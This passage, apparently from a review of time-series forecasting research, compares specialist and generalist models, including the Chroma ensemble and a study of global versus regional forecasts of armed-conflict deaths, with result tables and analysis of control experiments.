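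Bias is clearly the larger part of the error at every model size. But variance makes up almost a third of the error in the largest models, where ensembles of generalists also helped most, so the paper's suggestion that variance is negligible is too strong. The gains are smaller on real data partly because no ensemble can remove the noise in the outcomes.

Further training a specialist on one kind of data reduces its bias on that data but usually makes it less accurate on other kinds. An equal-weight average therefore mixes one or two suitable forecasts with several unsuitable ones. Replacing Chroma's weighted ensemble with an equal-weight average raised the quantile loss by 0.18, on a scale where repeating the last seasonal cycle scores 1. Weighting the models by validation accuracy instead raised it by 0.14, because poor models still had some influence.

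Chroma's own ensemble starts empty. At each of 100 steps, it adds the model that most reduces the combined validation error, and it can add the same model more than once. A model's final weight is its share of the additions, so an unsuitable specialist can end with zero weight. The typical ensemble contained only two or three models. On average, it performed slightly better than selecting one model, but the gain may not justify the extra computation.

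### Validation data, added training data and fine-tuning

Chroma's selection step needs recent outcomes from the new data set, which the single generalist doesn't use, so some of the gain from 0.960 to 0.880 comes from information about the target. The fairer baseline is the 0.942 for several generalists, since they had the same validation data. Selection also depends on a single validation window, so it could fail if conditions change afterwards. Users who know their data are hourly could choose the hourly specialist directly. The ensemble often gave high weight to specialists whose frequency or domain matched the task, but Kayaalp and colleagues didn't report how accurate a choice by label alone would be.

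The specialists may also have benefited from extra data. The researchers added data sets for frequencies and domains that the original training collection covered poorly, and used them only for the specialists. When they also trained generalists on the enlarged collection, they observed little change, though they gave no figures. The extra data therefore probably doesn't explain most of the gain. They trained only one set of specialists per size and division, so the results don't show how much the specialists' accuracy varies between training runs.

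A forecaster with recent outcomes could use them to fine-tune the generalist on the new data set instead of choosing a specialist. Kayaalp and colleagues found that 1,000 steps of fine-tuning produced strong forecasts but took nearly ten times as much computing as simple forecasting runs. Chroma achieved competitive accuracy with less computing than fine-tuning but more than the unadapted generalist. For these small models, the case for prepared specialists is therefore mostly that they need less computing than fine-tuning, and someone who forecasts a single data set repeatedly may prefer to fine-tune once.

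### Global and regional forecasts of armed conflict

Deaths in armed conflict are a hard test for specialist models, because conflicts differ between regions but violence is rare in the data. In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2026) forecast monthly fatalities in 13,110 grid cells across Africa and the Middle East. In their training data, fewer than 0.4% of cells recorded any deaths in an average month. One part of each model estimates the probability of violence, and another estimates the number of deaths if violence occurs.

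The researchers compared a global model with six regional ones. To define the regions, they used a clustering algorithm that found eleven areas from the locations of past violence, then merged the smaller areas until each region had at least 1,000 cell-months with fatalities. They also built a mixed model that used the global or the regional version for each region and each of the two parts, based on whichever combination had worked best over the previous three years.

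The table gives the continuous ranked probability score, which extends absolute error to forecast distributions. Lower values are better. The last column shows the score for always forecasting zero deaths.

| Test year | Global | Regional | Mixed | Always zero |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2018 | 0.1300 | 0.1376 | 0.1324 | 0.1444 |
| 2019 | 0.1010 | 0.1040 | 0.1011 | 0.1154 |
| 2020 | 0.1180 | 0.1221 | 0.1181 | 0.1319 |
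| 2021 | 0.9246 | 0.9293 | 0.9243 | 0.9398 |
| 2022 | 1.1274 | 1.1289 | 1.1263 | 1.1375 |
| 2023 | 0.2147 | 0.2207 | 0.2175 | 0.2236 |

The global model beat the regional models in all six years. The raw scores were close, and Mittermaier and colleagues describe the regional models as only slightly worse. But nearly all cells have no deaths, so even a forecast of zero everywhere gets a good raw score. The regional models' improvement over that forecast was 33–85% of the global model's. On a second measure, a version of the log loss, the regional models scored 14–21% worse than the global model.

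The mixed model was narrowly best in 2021 and 2022, by 0.0003 and 0.0011. These leads are weak evidence for regional specialists because a few extreme events dominate the scores for those years. The gate also had little reliable evidence for choosing versions. Using only one or two past years gave worse forecasts, and using five didn't help, which the researchers attribute to large changes in performance from year to year.

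Two features of the design help explain why the specialists lost. Each region had few examples of violence, particularly for the part of the model that estimates the number of deaths. The global model also received each cell's geography, population and conflict history, so it could treat regions differently without separate models. Mittermaier and colleagues suggest that regional models could also use local data that don't exist for the whole area. Any gain from this would come from the added information, and their experiment didn't test it.

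### How much the controls explain

The table below compares the gains from specialists with those from uninformative controls, each as a percentage reduction in the error of a single global model. The studies used different error measures, so the figures are comparable only within a row. The gains for M4 and hospital data are for groups clustered by shape.

| Comparison | Specialists | Control | Type of control |
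|---|---:|---:|---|
| Linear regression, M4 monthly | 6.5% | 0.3% | Random groups |
| Recurrent networks, M4 monthly | 5.1% | 1.2% | Random groups |
| Recurrent networks, hospital | 2.0% | 2.0% | Random groups |
| Corrections to PatchTST | 12.4% | 6.3% | Random experts |
| Corrections to iTransformer | 7.6% | 1.2% | Random experts |
| Chroma, by frequency, 4 million parameters | 8.3% | 1.9% | Selected generalists |
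| Chroma, by domain, 4 million parameters | 2.2% | 1.9% | Selected generalists |

Even within one study, the share of a gain that comes from specialization can range from almost none to more than three quarters. Extra capacity mattered most for PatchTST, probably because almost any addition appears to help a forecaster that has much error left to correct.

Averaging similar models usually contributed less. Averaging recurrent networks trained from different random seeds changed their error by less than 1% on five of the eight data sets, made it more than 1% worse on M4 and tourism, and reduced it by 4% only on the small CIF 2016 collection. Averaging different kinds of model, as in the combinations with exponential smoothing and ARIMA, was far more effective.

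None of these controls separates the effect of specialized parameters from the effect of knowing the group. Neither the shared correction nor Chroma's generalists received the group as an input, and in Montero-Manso and Hyndman's M4 experiment, adding such inputs removed the specialists' advantage. In the conflict study, the global model had detailed information about each location and beat the regional specialists.
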